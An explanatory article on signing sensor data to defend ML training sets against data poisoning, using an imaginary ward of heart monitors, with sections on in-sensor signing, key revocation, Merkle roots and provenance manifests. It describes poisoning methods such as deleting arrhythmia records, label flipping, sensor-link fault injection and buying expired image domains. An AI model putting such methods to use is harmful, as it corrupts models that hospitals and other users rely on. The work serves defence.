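# Signed sensor data as a defence against data poisoning: what signatures prevent and what they leave open

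## What a signature proves about a record, and what it cannot prove about a dataset

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves badly or does what the attacker wants. Digital signatures are one defence. A sensor with a secret key can sign each measurement as it records it, and anyone who later trains a model on the measurements can check that each one came from that sensor and that nobody has altered it since. Banks, email systems and software distributors already use the same technique. But a training set, unlike a single payment or email, is a collection of records, and valid signatures on the records it contains do not show whether any are missing.

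The running example is an imaginary hospital ward where twenty bedside heart monitors each produce one record an hour for 500 hours, or 10,000 records in total. A *record* is one item of data as the device signs it. Here it contains the monitor's number, the hour, the heart rate, a short trace of the heart signal, and the monitor's own label for the rhythm, either "normal" or "arrhythmia" (an irregular heartbeat). Of these records, 1,000 show an arrhythmia. The hospital wants to train a model that recognises arrhythmias, and an attacker with access to the files on their way from the monitors to the training run wants that model to fail.

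### Five ways to tamper with a training set

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, write S for the original training set and S′ for the one that reaches the learning algorithm. Poisoning turns S into S′, and the attacker succeeds if the resulting model is markedly worse. "Worse" can mean a higher error rate over all future cases, or an error on one case the attacker picked in advance, such as a particular patient, while the model does well on everybody else. The attacker's budget, b, is the number of examples they may change.

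Changing a small share of a dataset can be enough to make a model fail on a chosen case. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which manipulating 1% of a dataset made a classifier get a chosen image wrong 90% of the time. On the ward, 1% is 100 records. Gao and colleagues proved that learning can withstand an attacker who replaces examples, provided the share the attacker can replace shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If that share stays fixed, no learning algorithm can give this protection for some simple linear classifiers. In their experiments, the models with the best ordinary accuracy, including neural networks, were often easier to fool on a chosen case, perhaps because they fit individual training examples so closely.

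The same paper sorts attackers into classes by what they may do to S:

- **Replacing:** the attacker swaps up to b examples for arbitrary others, so that |S′| = |S|.
- **Label flipping:** the attacker changes the labels of up to b examples and leaves the rest of each example alone.
- **Adding:** S ⊆ S′, with at most b new examples.
- **Removing:** S′ ⊆ S, with at most b examples gone.
- **Adding or removing:** the attacker takes out up to b examples and then puts in up to b arbitrary ones.

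In every class, the attacker may also put the final set in any order. The classes are built from five basic operations on records: add, alter, relabel, remove and reorder.

Chen and colleagues similarly sort attacks into insertion, deletion, modification and combinations of these. They leave out the combination of insertion and deletion because deleting k examples and inserting k new ones has the same effect as modifying k. Gao and colleagues likewise treat replacing examples as nearly equal in power to adding or removing them, except that replacing keeps the size of the set fixed. This simplification is reasonable for unsigned data, but with signed data insertion and deletion have to be considered separately, because signatures block insertion and do not prevent deletion.

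### Hashes, keys and signatures

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the *hash* or digest. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that nobody be able to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for the data. If a single digit of a heart rate changes, the hash of the record changes too.

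A *signature scheme* consists of three algorithms, and the usual account of them goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*:

- **Key generation** produces a matched pair of keys. The *private key* stays secret with its owner, and the *public key* may go to anyone. The algorithm has to use randomness, since otherwise an attacker could run it again and get the same private key.
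- **Signing** takes a record r and the private key, and returns a signature σ.
- **Verifying** takes r, σ and the public key, and returns true or false.

The *signer* is whichever device or person holds the private key. In most NIST-approved schemes, the signer hashes the record and then signs the hash, so the signature stays short however long the record is.

A signature scheme is worth using because of its *unforgeability*, which means that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's demanding definition lets the attacker choose messages, have the real signer sign them, and use the results to choose the next ones. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible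 chance of winning. On the ward, having all 10,000 signed records would give an attacker no useful help in forging a 10,001st.

This generous assumption about the attacker suits sensors fairly well. Someone who can influence what a sensor measures can get signatures on measurements they choose, for instance by moving the electrodes from one patient to another. The monitor then signs a genuine measurement of the wrong patient's heart. Goldwasser and colleagues do not count this as forgery, because the real signer did sign the message. Passing on an existing signature is not forgery either, "any more than passing around an authentic handwritten signature is an instance of forgery". An attacker who receives 10,000 genuine signed records and passes on only 9,000 of them has therefore not forged anything.

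Unforgeability protects against *forging* but not *concealing*. Forging means getting a record accepted that the named signer never signed, including an altered copy of a genuine record. Concealing means keeping genuine signed records out of the dataset while leaving the rest untouched.

Even that guarantee depends on knowing whose public key is whose. NIST points out that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. Verification will succeed because the signature matches the key. The hospital therefore needs a list of the twenty monitors' public keys from a source the attacker cannot edit. The usual solution is a *certificate*, a statement that ties a public key to its owner and is signed by an authority the verifier already trusts. An attacker who adds a twenty-first key to the list can sign any number of invented records without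 breaking any cryptography.

If the verifier has the right keys, a valid signature assures them that the record came from the stated source and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It also provides evidence that would convince a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown the record later (*non-repudiation*). These assurances apply only to records the verifier has received, so they do not show whether any records failed to arrive.

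### How firm the guarantee is

Unforgeability always depends on some mathematical problem being hard. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proved that forging a signature in their scheme is as hard as splitting a large number into its prime factors, which nobody knew how to do quickly. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (Flamini, Sciarretta and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of such proofs, which show that any successful method of forging signatures could be used to help solve the hard problem. If that problem turns out to be easier than people thought, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that signatures are hard to forge.

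This became a practical worry in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers as well as conventional ones. US security agencies urged a faster move to those standards.

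Claims about which signature schemes are in trouble rest on inference. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reviewed the algorithms that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of the widely used P-256 and Ed25519 signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that this conclusion does not appear in the agency's guidance. But Google's plans for its Chrome browser fit Valsorda's reading. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting certification-authority keys that rely on P-256 signatures, and that Google gave no reason.

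The cautious course for a hospital choosing a scheme now is to follow Valsorda, who recommends ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, with 3,072-bit RSA or the larger P-384 curve as stopgaps for systems that cannot yet run it. Existing archives are harder to protect. Anyone who learns to forge a monitor's signature can forge one on a record dated three years ago as easily as on one dated today, so a break would also cast doubt on old records unless somebody had already established what they contained in some other way. Such a break would make forging a threat again, but it would not make concealing records any easier, since that never required breaking the scheme.

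### One altered reading, one deleted record

Suppose that at hour 212, monitor 7 signs a record with a heart rate of 148 and the label "arrhythmia". The attacker then changes 148 to 84. When the hospital checks the record against monitor 7's public key, verification fails because the hash of the altered record doesn't match the signature. The attacker can't reuse the signature from hour 213 either, because it is valid only for that hour's record. To sign the altered record, the attacker would need monitor 7's private key.

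If the hospital's software stops and reports the failed signature check, the hospital discovers the attack. If the software quietly discards any record that fails and carries on, the attacker can delete an arrhythmia record by altering it.

Now suppose that the attacker deletes the record. The hospital receives 9,999 records and all of them pass verification, because the deleted record's signature was deleted with it and no other signature refers to it. If the attacker deletes 900 of the 1,000 arrhythmia records, the remaining 9,100 records are all valid, but the share that show an arrhythmia drops from 10% to about 1.1%.

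The general statement is short. Let S now be the set of records that the monitors actually signed, and let T be the training set that the hospital receives. The hospital accepts T if every record in it verifies. Unforgeability means that, apart from a negligible chance, an accepted T contains only records from S:

T passes ⇒ T ⊆ S

The reverse holds as well. Every record in S has a valid signature, so any selection from S passes:

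T ⊆ S ⇒ T passes

The check therefore accepts every subset of S, including the empty set, and nothing else. If S contains 10,000 records, it has 2^10,000 subsets.

*Completeness* is the property that a dataset contains every record it is supposed to contain. If the hospital is supposed to have everything the monitors signed, completeness means T = S, which is true of only one of the 2^10,000 subsets. Checking records one at a time cannot establish completeness, however strong the cryptography. If such a test accepts S because every record passes, it must also accept S with a record missing, since the remaining records have already passed.

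Gao and colleagues define the removing attacker by the same condition, T ⊆ S, plus a limit on how many examples the attacker may remove. Signing every record therefore does not restrict that attacker, though it restricts the others considerably. An attacker who could add and remove records can now only remove them, and one who could replace records with invented ones can no longer use invented ones.

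Gao and colleagues treat datasets as multisets, in which the same example may occur more than once, so an attacker can add to a dataset without forging anything by pasting in a genuine record fifty times. All fifty copies verify. The hospital can easily catch this if the signature covers each record's device number and time, because no monitor should have two records for the same hour, but it has to check. S itself can also be incomplete. If somebody unplugs monitor 12 for a night, it signs nothing, and a dataset containing every signed record still lacks the records that the ward's schedule called for. A signature on one record cannot show whether the dataset is complete, because that depends on what the dataset was supposed to contain.

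In this example, twenty monitors each producing one record an hour for 500 hours must yield 10,000 records, so anyone who knows the schedule can detect a missing record by counting. But that knowledge comes from outside the individual signatures, and many sensors have no fixed schedule. A camera triggered by motion could produce forty images in a day, or none, without any tampering.

One could also sign the set as a whole, and the standard tool for this is the *Merkle root*. To compute it, one hashes each of the 10,000 records, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains after fourteen rounds. The root depends on every record, but proving that a given record went into it takes only the neighbouring hash from each round, fourteen at most, instead of the other 9,999 records. Flamini and colleagues class Merkle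 trees among *commitments*: once somebody has published the root, they cannot later claim that it represents different content. If a trusted party computes the root over all 10,000 records and signs it, a hospital that receives 9,999 will calculate a different root and know that something is wrong. But if an attacker deletes a record before the root is computed, anybody can compute a valid root from the remaining 9,999. The root's value as a check on completeness therefore depends on who computes it and when.

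For signatures on individual records, with no count and no root to compare against, the five operations come out as follows.

| Operation | On the ward | Does record-by-record signing detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Insert an invented record in monitor 7's name | Yes, though a repeated copy of a genuine record verifies |
| Alter | Change a heart rate from 148 to 84 | Yes |
| Relabel | Change "arrhythmia" to "normal" | Yes if the signature covers the label; no if someone attaches labels later without signing them |
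| Remove | Delete the record for hour 212 | No |
| Reorder | Shuffle the records in the file | No, though signed times let the verifier sort them again |

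## Signing data at the sensor

A signature protects a record only after it is signed. If someone changes monitor 7's heart rate reading from 148 to 84 just before signing, the hospital receives a valid signature on 84. Anyone building a signed dataset therefore has to first decide where to sign the data on the path from the physical event to the stored file.

### Four places to sign

Signing is easiest on a server. The twenty monitors send unsigned readings over the hospital network, and the server signs them as they arrive. The hospital has one key to guard instead of twenty, and old monitors need no changes. But the signature covers only what reaches the signing step, so false readings can still enter before it, on the network, in a gateway that collects readings from several beds, or in the server's own software.

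When the monitor's own processor signs the data, an attacker can't alter it on the network without being detected. False data can still come from malicious software on the processor, or from the wiring that carries measurements to it from the sensor chip. *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes several attacks on MIPI, a standard link between a camera's image sensor and its processor. Attackers can inject electrical faults into the link, route the image through a device that rewrites it, or disturb the signal from outside with electromagnetic interference. In the paper's own test, injected faults altered 50 images of stop signs on their way to a classifier that was 96% accurate on clean images, and it classified all 50 as 60 km/h speed limit signs. The test targeted a finished model, but the same equipment could corrupt images on their way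 into a training set, and a processor that signs what it receives would sign the corrupted images.

A separate security chip, such as the trusted platform module in many computers, keeps the private key where malicious software cannot copy it. But the chip signs whatever data it receives, including false data introduced on the wire from the sensor, in the processor, or on the link to the security chip. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, where they write that such modules typically act only after the device has digitised the data and moved it from one chip to another.

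Cardes and colleagues propose signing on the sensor chip itself, in the same piece of silicon that turns the physical signal into numbers. This leaves no exposed digital link, so an attacker has to work on the analogue side. In cameras that put the light-sensitive layer and the converter on separate stacked pieces of silicon, they would sign on the piece that does the conversion. An attacker could still separate the two pieces and feed in thousands of analogue signals through microscopic contacts, but that would take a cleanroom. Staging a scene, for example by holding a screen up to the lens, is much cheaper, and signing cannot prevent it wherever it is done.

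A hospital cannot add a signing circuit to the sensor chips in monitors it already owns. For those monitors, the realistic options are to sign data in the processor or in a security chip. The hospital can ask for signing on the sensor chip when it buys new devices.

### The ETH Zurich sensor

Cardes and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, built a working example. Their chip measures about 3 by 3.8 millimetres and picks up the small voltages that heart and nerve cells produce. It turns them into a stream of one million bits a second, which a hashing circuit on the same chip reads continuously. Every 10.24 seconds the circuit closes a *block* and outputs its hash:

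hash_n = SHA-256(data_n ‖ hash_(n−1) ‖ flag_n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, and ‖ means joining end to end. Each block contains 10.24 million bits of measurements, the hash of the previous block and an 8-bit flag that marks a restart. The hash and the flag help to reveal missing blocks. The first block has no predecessor, so it contains a *token* instead of a previous hash. The token is a number fetched from outside just before recording.

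A second circuit signs the hash with RSA, a scheme that would fail if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. It raises the hash to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after division by a public 1024-bit number N:

signature_n = (hash_n)^d mod N

The calculation takes less than half a second, and the circuit does it once with each of two keys. One key is permanently wired into the chip. The other is optional, and an owner can load it to add their own signature. Each 1024-bit signature covers a block ten thousand times its size.

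The block is also the smallest piece of data that anyone can check. To verify one heartbeat, a verifier needs the whole 10.24-second block that contains it. Shorter blocks would allow finer checks but need more signatures, and signing takes more circuitry and power than hashing. Cardes and colleagues estimate that modern chips could sign 60 blocks a second at gigabit data rates, which is enough to sign every frame of a live video separately. The chip can send measurements immediately and the signature afterwards.

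The signatures go to a public repository that records when each one arrived. The trial used Sokol, a test version of a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers share and that is meant to be impossible to rewrite. The researchers first uploaded the two public keys. Software then fetched the hash of the ledger's latest entry and loaded it into the chip as the token. After each block, the software published the signature and noted its location in the ledger. A finished record contains the data, the signature, and a pointer to the ledger entry. The measurements can stay private, although a steady run of uploads may reveal when somebody is using the device.

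In the trial the chip recorded heart-muscle cells growing in a dish. It captured and signed two consecutive blocks, or 20.48 seconds of signal.

### Bounding the time of a recording

The token and the upload together show that the chip made the recording between the time the token became public and the time the signature reached the repository.

1. Nobody can predict the hash of a ledger entry before the entry exists, so nobody had the token before A.
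2. The token is part of what the chip hashed, so the chip cannot have finished the hash before A.
3. The signature was in the repository at B, so the chip had finished by then.

The recording therefore took place between A and B. For the heart cells, the 20-second recording took place between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021.

The later bound holds wherever the signing happens, because a signature that reached the repository on Tuesday must have been made by then. The earlier bound depends on signing at the sensor. Otherwise, a server could take a three-year-old heart trace from a disk, combine it with this morning's token and sign the result. The signature would verify, and the trace would appear to date from today. A chip that hashes only its own sensor's current measurements prevents this.

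The width of the window depends on how the operator runs the system. A monitor that takes a fresh token every hour and uploads at the end of the hour can place each record within about an hour. A river gauge that connects once a week has a window of a week. Cardes and colleagues suggest batching or delaying uploads to hide patterns of use, but every hour of delay widens the window by an hour. Their prototype puts a token only in the first block of a recording, so anyone checking a later block must follow the sequence back to the start. More frequent tokens would let a verifier date each block separately.

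### The prototype's weaknesses

IOB's press release on the chip, *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), claims that "there is no opportunity to tamper with the data before it is secured". Cardes and colleagues, however, expect that an attacker would have to open the chip, either to extract the key or to feed in false signals. They call this difficult and costly but do not rule it out.

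The prototype falls well short of even that standard, as its designers acknowledge. It cannot generate its own keys, so they know the private keys and could sign manipulated data. It has no protection against reverse engineering. Its 1024-bit RSA keys are a third of the length Valsorda recommends even as a stopgap.

The chip also fills the unused space around each 256-bit hash with zeros, which Cardes and colleagues call unsuitable wherever security matters. In RSA, multiplying the signature on a by the signature on b gives a valid signature on a × b, because a^d × b^d = (ab)^d. Proper padding gives the signed number a fixed or randomised structure that such products almost never have. With zeros, the number signed is just the hash, which is fairly small. An attacker who has collected many signatures can look for a false record whose hash they can build up by multiplication, which would let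 them forge its signature.

Known techniques can fix the padding and the key length, but linking keys to devices is harder. The prototype offers no way to prove that a published public key belongs to a particular chip, or to any chip. A better circuit alone would not solve this, because somebody has to vouch for the link. The trial also covered only two blocks, recorded by the people who built the device. It showed that the circuits work on a real biological signal but did not test them against an attacker.

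### Looking after the keys

A device should generate its own private key and never release it. In the design that Cardes and colleagues propose for production, the manufacturer triggers key generation on the chip and can read out only the public key. Even the device's owner can then sign only what the sensor records.

A chip's key can come from the tiny physical differences between it and other chips. A *physically unclonable function* turns these differences into a number that the chip can reproduce but nobody can easily copy. The chip does not have to store its key permanently, which leaves less for a thief to extract. The image sensor in *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* uses small voltage differences between neighbouring pixels. Across 15 sensors, the 128-bit numbers from different devices were clearly distinct. Repeated readings of one device differed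 by only about 2 bits on average under the worst conditions tested, few enough for error correction to remove.

That image sensor, however, produces a *message authentication code* rather than a signature. Sender and receiver both calculate this tag from the same secret. The processor stores a copy of the sensor's number when the two are first paired, so it could forge any tag it can check. This is good enough for a car that only needs to verify data from its own camera. A hospital that wants to convince an outside auditor needs signatures, because the auditor can check them without being able to make them.

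Registration connects the public key to a physical device. A usable register for the ward would list each monitor's serial number, its public key, the date it entered service and the person who confirmed the match. Cardes and colleagues base the security of their whole system on a private key that nobody can access, an authentic public key from the manufacturer, and a repository that nobody can rewrite. The register has to supply the authentic public key.

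Sooner or later a key will leak or a monitor will disappear, and the hospital must then *revoke* the key, which means announcing that verifiers should no longer accept it. The announcement needs a date. Verifiers have to compare that date with the time the repository received each signature, since a thief with the key can write any time they like inside a record. Suppose a technician last saw monitor 7 on 3 March and the ward noticed on 20 March that it was gone:

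| When the signature reached the repository | What to do with the record |
|---|---|
| Before 3 March | Keep it |
| From 3 to 20 March | Set it aside until other evidence supports it |
| After 20 March | Reject it |
| Never | Treat it as unsigned, whatever date it carries |

Cardes and colleagues argue that neither a stolen device nor a broken signature scheme can cast doubt on earlier recordings, because their authenticity was settled when they were made. This holds only for records whose signatures were in the repository before the theft or break. A hospital that signs its records but publishes nothing is not protected. An attacker could also use revocation to get genuine data thrown out, by publishing monitor 7's signing key and so putting its recent records under suspicion. Because doubtful records may be genuine, setting them aside is safer than deleting them.

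### Signatures that must last for decades

A flood record or a heart trace from 2026 may still be useful training data in 2050, so its signature must still be trustworthy then. The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December 2026 is of limited help in choosing a signature scheme because it names no algorithm and does not mention signatures. It does not directly answer whether anyone can now forge an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. A companion statement from the NSA and two other US agencies confirms that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but also names no algorithm.

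According to the companies' statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Somebody else could therefore have found them earlier, so a hospital still cannot assume that every archived signature made before December 2026 is safe. The companies have also moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they do not consider the problem remote.

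According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme that Valsorda recommends, but Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind it a few days earlier. ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standard schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and that the best practical attacks ignore this structure. Anthropic's new algorithms exploit it, but they need a quantum computer and gain an advantage only when a parameter called the degree is extremely large. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1024. Ryan concludes that ML-DSA is not broken but that cryptographers should reassess how strong its keys are, and advises existing users to change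 nothing for now.

Two days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". That doubt hardly matters for a web connection that lasts a few seconds, but it does for a sensor archive that has to last for decades. ML-DSA is still the best default for new sensors, but it would be unwise for a thirty-year archive to depend on it alone.

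One precaution is to sign every record with two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. The ETH Zurich chip already calculates two signatures per block, but both are RSA. Its user can replace one of the keys but not the algorithm, because the circuit can do only RSA. In general, the fixed circuit that makes signing hardware hard to subvert also makes it hard to upgrade. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. This could easily happen to a gauge set in a riverbed or a sensor sealed inside a turbine. Otto reports that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and a buyer of long-lived sensors could reasonably set the same condition.

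Records that already exist need *re-signing*. The original device may be long gone, so the archive does the work:

1. It verifies each old signature while people still trust the old scheme.
2. It bundles the record with the old signature, the device's public key and the evidence of the upload time.
3. It computes a Merkle root over all the bundles, signs the root with a newer scheme, and publishes the result with a date.

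For the ward's 10,000 records this takes one new signature. Later verifiers can conclude that the archive held these exact records on that date, with signatures that people then had reason to trust. The archive has to repeat the process before the newer scheme weakens. If it starts only after somebody has learned to break the old scheme, it may put a sound new signature on a forgery.

If a record's hash is published in a public repository, anyone can later check that the record has not changed, even if the signature scheme is broken, as long as the hash function remains secure. But the repository must survive, and a blockchain also relies on cryptography, so an archive should keep dated copies of the entries it depends on.

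### Which sensors to sign first

Few operators can replace every sensor at once. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) offers a way to decide which sensors to replace first in industrial machinery. It studies controllers designed directly from recordings of a machine's inputs (the commands sent to it) and outputs (the sensor readings), without a physical model. In the paper's setting, some recordings are in protected storage, and an attacker who knows everything about the machine can change the others at will.

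They prove that no test on the dataset alone can reliably detect such an attack. The proof constructs two different plants that produce identical files. Suppose each plant has a protected temperature sensor and an unprotected pressure sensor. In the first plant, the temperature reads 20 and the pressure 50, and nobody has touched the data. In the second, the pressure sensor also responds to temperature and reads 70, but the attacker subtracts the temperature from every stored pressure value, which leaves 50. The files match at every time step, so any detector must give the same answer for both plants and will miss the attack if it passes the clean data.

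Adding more unprotected sensors does not help, and neither does knowing that the attacker can reach only a few of them. Engineers with a model of the machine can check sensors against one another because they know how the readings should be related. Here, that relationship is one of the things that has to be learned from the data.

Shinohara and colleagues also show that unprotected data cannot improve any worst-case guarantee. For any machine that fits the protected recordings, some attack would explain the difference between its true outputs and the unprotected files, whatever those files contain. The unprotected data therefore rules out no further machines, and no controller designed from the stored data alone can be guaranteed to keep an unprotected output within a hard limit. The researchers advise protecting every output that has a hard safety limit. In a boiler with a maximum pressure,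 for example, the pressure sensor should get a signing key before a temperature sensor that only helps efficiency.

They also propose a remedy for operators who have protected only some channels. The controller starts with the protected recordings alone and adds small random variations to its commands. It learns from live measurements how the unprotected outputs depend on recent commands and protected outputs, and uses this relationship to reconstruct what the poisoned files should have contained. Then it switches to the full, repaired dataset.

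They tested this in a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, where the recordings of position and angle were protected and the recordings of speed were poisoned. A standard controller that used all the data lost control in all 20 trials. One that used only the protected data followed its targets but broke the speed limit. The repaired version also broke the limit slightly at first, before it had learned enough, and then kept to it. This early violation supports their advice, because speed had a hard limit and its recordings were unprotected.

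The remedy requires a linear machine and measurements free of noise. The protected outputs must also be *observable*, meaning that they contain enough information to work out the machine's full internal state. After the outputs with hard limits, the second priority is therefore to sign enough others to meet this condition. The recorded commands must be protected too, so the command log needs signatures even though it doesn't come from a sensor. While the controller is learning, the live readings from every sensor must be genuine, including those from sensors whose stored recordings the attacker may have changed.

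In this work, a "protected" recording must also meet a stricter condition than being signed. The mathematics assumes that it matches the sensor's output exactly at every time step. Signing on the sensor chip comes close to ensuring that nobody has altered the values, but with signing on a server, they can be altered anywhere between the sensor and the server. The method also needs an unbroken sequence, so if signed readings are missing, the operator has to recover them or repeat the recording.

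## Keeping the proof intact from the sensor to the trained model

A model rarely trains on the exact bytes that a sensor signed. For example, monitor 7's record for hour 212 has a heart rate of 148 and the label "arrhythmia". Before training, a cardiologist reviews the label, and software removes the monitor number and the hour because together they could identify the patient. One script resamples the heart trace to the length the model expects, and another merges the record with thousands of others into a single file. These steps are all legitimate, but each produces data that monitor 7 never signed.

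Verification fails after any such change, because the hash changes whether the edit is harmless or malicious. Writing 148 as 148.0 gives a different hash, and so does saving a scan at half its resolution. A scheme that tolerated harmless changes would need a definition of "harmless", and attackers would look for damaging changes that fit it. Lossless compression is reversible, so unpacking the file restores the original bytes and the old signature works again. Resampling discards information, so nobody can reverse it.

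De-identification causes a second problem. It protects the patient by removing the monitor number and the hour, but the verifier needs the monitor number to know which public key to use and the hour to spot duplicates.

### Three ways to carry the proof forward

The simplest remedy is to keep every original with its signature and treat processed versions as new files. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and partners in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends this for images that a team resizes, crops or flips and then stores. A verifier can rerun the processing code on the originals and compare the results with the stored versions. The code has to give identical output each time, and a new version of a resampling library may round differently. The verifier also needs permission to see the originals, which rules out most outsiders when the data comes from patients.

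The second remedy is for whoever processes a record to verify the input, then sign a statement containing the hash of the input, the hash of the output and the name of the software. A verifier can follow these statements back to the sensor without seeing the intermediate files. But the signature on a statement proves only who made it. An attacker who controls the resampling server can sign a statement that an invented trace came from a genuine record.

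The third remedy replaces that claim with a mathematical proof. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the main tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a resampled trace t, the hospital would prove that it holds a record r and a signature σ such that

Verify(r, σ, public key) = true and f(r) = t

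where f is the resampling program. The trace, the program and the public key are public, while r and σ never leave the hospital. If naming the key would reveal the bed, the hospital can prove instead that σ verifies under one of the ward's twenty keys.

Such proofs take far more computation than the processing itself, so they suit short, fixed operations such as cropping or deleting a field. They cannot cover a cardiologist's label, because she does not produce it by running a program on the heart trace.

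| Remedy | What the verifier needs | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | The originals and the processing code | The sensor's key |
| Sign each step | The chain of signed statements | Everyone who signed a step |
| Prove the transformation | The proof and the processed record | The sensor's key and the proof system |

For the ward, it makes sense to keep the original data in the hospital, sign each processing step for everyday use, and use proofs only for de-identified data that leaves the hospital.

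### Manifests, from VAMP to C2PA

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design for signing each step. Stokes, England and Kane, who were at Microsoft Research, adapted it from a system for authenticating images, video and audio.

Its central element is the *manifest*, a small file that describes another file. It holds an identifier, one or more hashes of the contents, and pointers to the manifests of whatever the file was made from. The publisher signs it with a certified key. A manifest can sit inside the data file or beside it, for example as `training.csv.man` next to `training.csv`. Keeping it separate avoids adding a header to the data, which could break existing training code.

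VAMP can hash a file in three ways. A small file gets one hash. A large file can be cut into chunks of equal length, each with its own hash, so that several processors can check it at once. The third method aligns the chunks with *minibatches*, the small groups of records that a model learns from one after another, because lines of text vary in length and equal chunks would split records. The training program can then recheck each minibatch as it loads it. If it checked the file only once at the start, it would miss any change an attacker made during training.

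However, every batch size needs its own list of hashes. The ward's 10,000 records make 157 batches of 64 or 79 batches of 128. Hashing each record separately, as in a Merkle tree, avoids this problem.

A *transformation manifest* records that one file came from others, for example an unpacked dataset from a compressed one, or a model from its training and validation sets. VAMP also has *facsimiles*, datasets that the publisher considers related, such as a full set and a sample drawn from it. Only the publisher vouches for that relationship, so the curator can choose any subset.

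Stokes and colleagues make the strong assumption that every computer's operating system, the web service, the manifest database, the software tools, the certificate authorities and the public ledger that records the manifests are all secure. Yet they also list insiders among the likely attackers, and an insider may well control one of those computers. Protection also begins only when the dataset's creator signs, which may be long after the sensor recorded the data. To protect the data before then, the hospital would have to check each monitor's signature before creating the manifest and keep those signatures with the data.

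The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that sets a standard for signed histories of media files, has since taken up the idea. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and applies C2PA's signed manifests, called *Content Credentials*, to datasets and models. A top-level credential lists every file in the dataset as an "ingredient", with its address and hash. An image can also carry its own credential, so a camera's signature can remain in place when the image is included in a signed dataset.

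The hash in that list does more for security than the address, because a substituted image would fail the hash check. The NSA guidance describes attackers who buy expired web domains that lists of training images still point to, and then change the content there. An attacker could gain enough control to poison one large image collection for as little as $60.

C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is split or even the order of the training data. A model's credential can list its training data. The credential for a *fine-tuned* model, one trained further for a new purpose, lists both the original model and the extra data. If the hospital later finds a bad batch of records, it can use these links to find every model trained on it.

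Statistical comparison cannot prove that the parts were not "cherry picked", although the guidance suggests it can. If somebody removes 900 arrhythmia records before dividing the data, the three parts will still resemble one another.

### Signing labels together with the data

The ward's monitors sign their own labels, but in many datasets people add the labels afterwards. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes signing each item and its label as a pair. If the two were signed separately, an attacker could take a genuine signed "normal" from one record and attach it to another, but a signature over the pair would no longer match after that swap.

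Raff and colleagues also describe the attacks that remain possible. An attacker could alter an image before it reaches the labeller, so that it gets a correct label but still misleads the model. The attacker could also get hired as a labeller and sign wrong labels, which is harder if several people label each item, or do both. These attacks affect only new data, so the defender can go back to an earlier signed version.

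The same paper rates poisoning as unrealistic for most companies, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. An experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) casts doubt on whether an attacker needs to change that much. Dahme, a partner at an investment firm, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%.

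Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset. Over three training runs, the model then classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 100%). Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The training set contained only about 182 truck recordings, so the attack mislabelled about a quarter of them.

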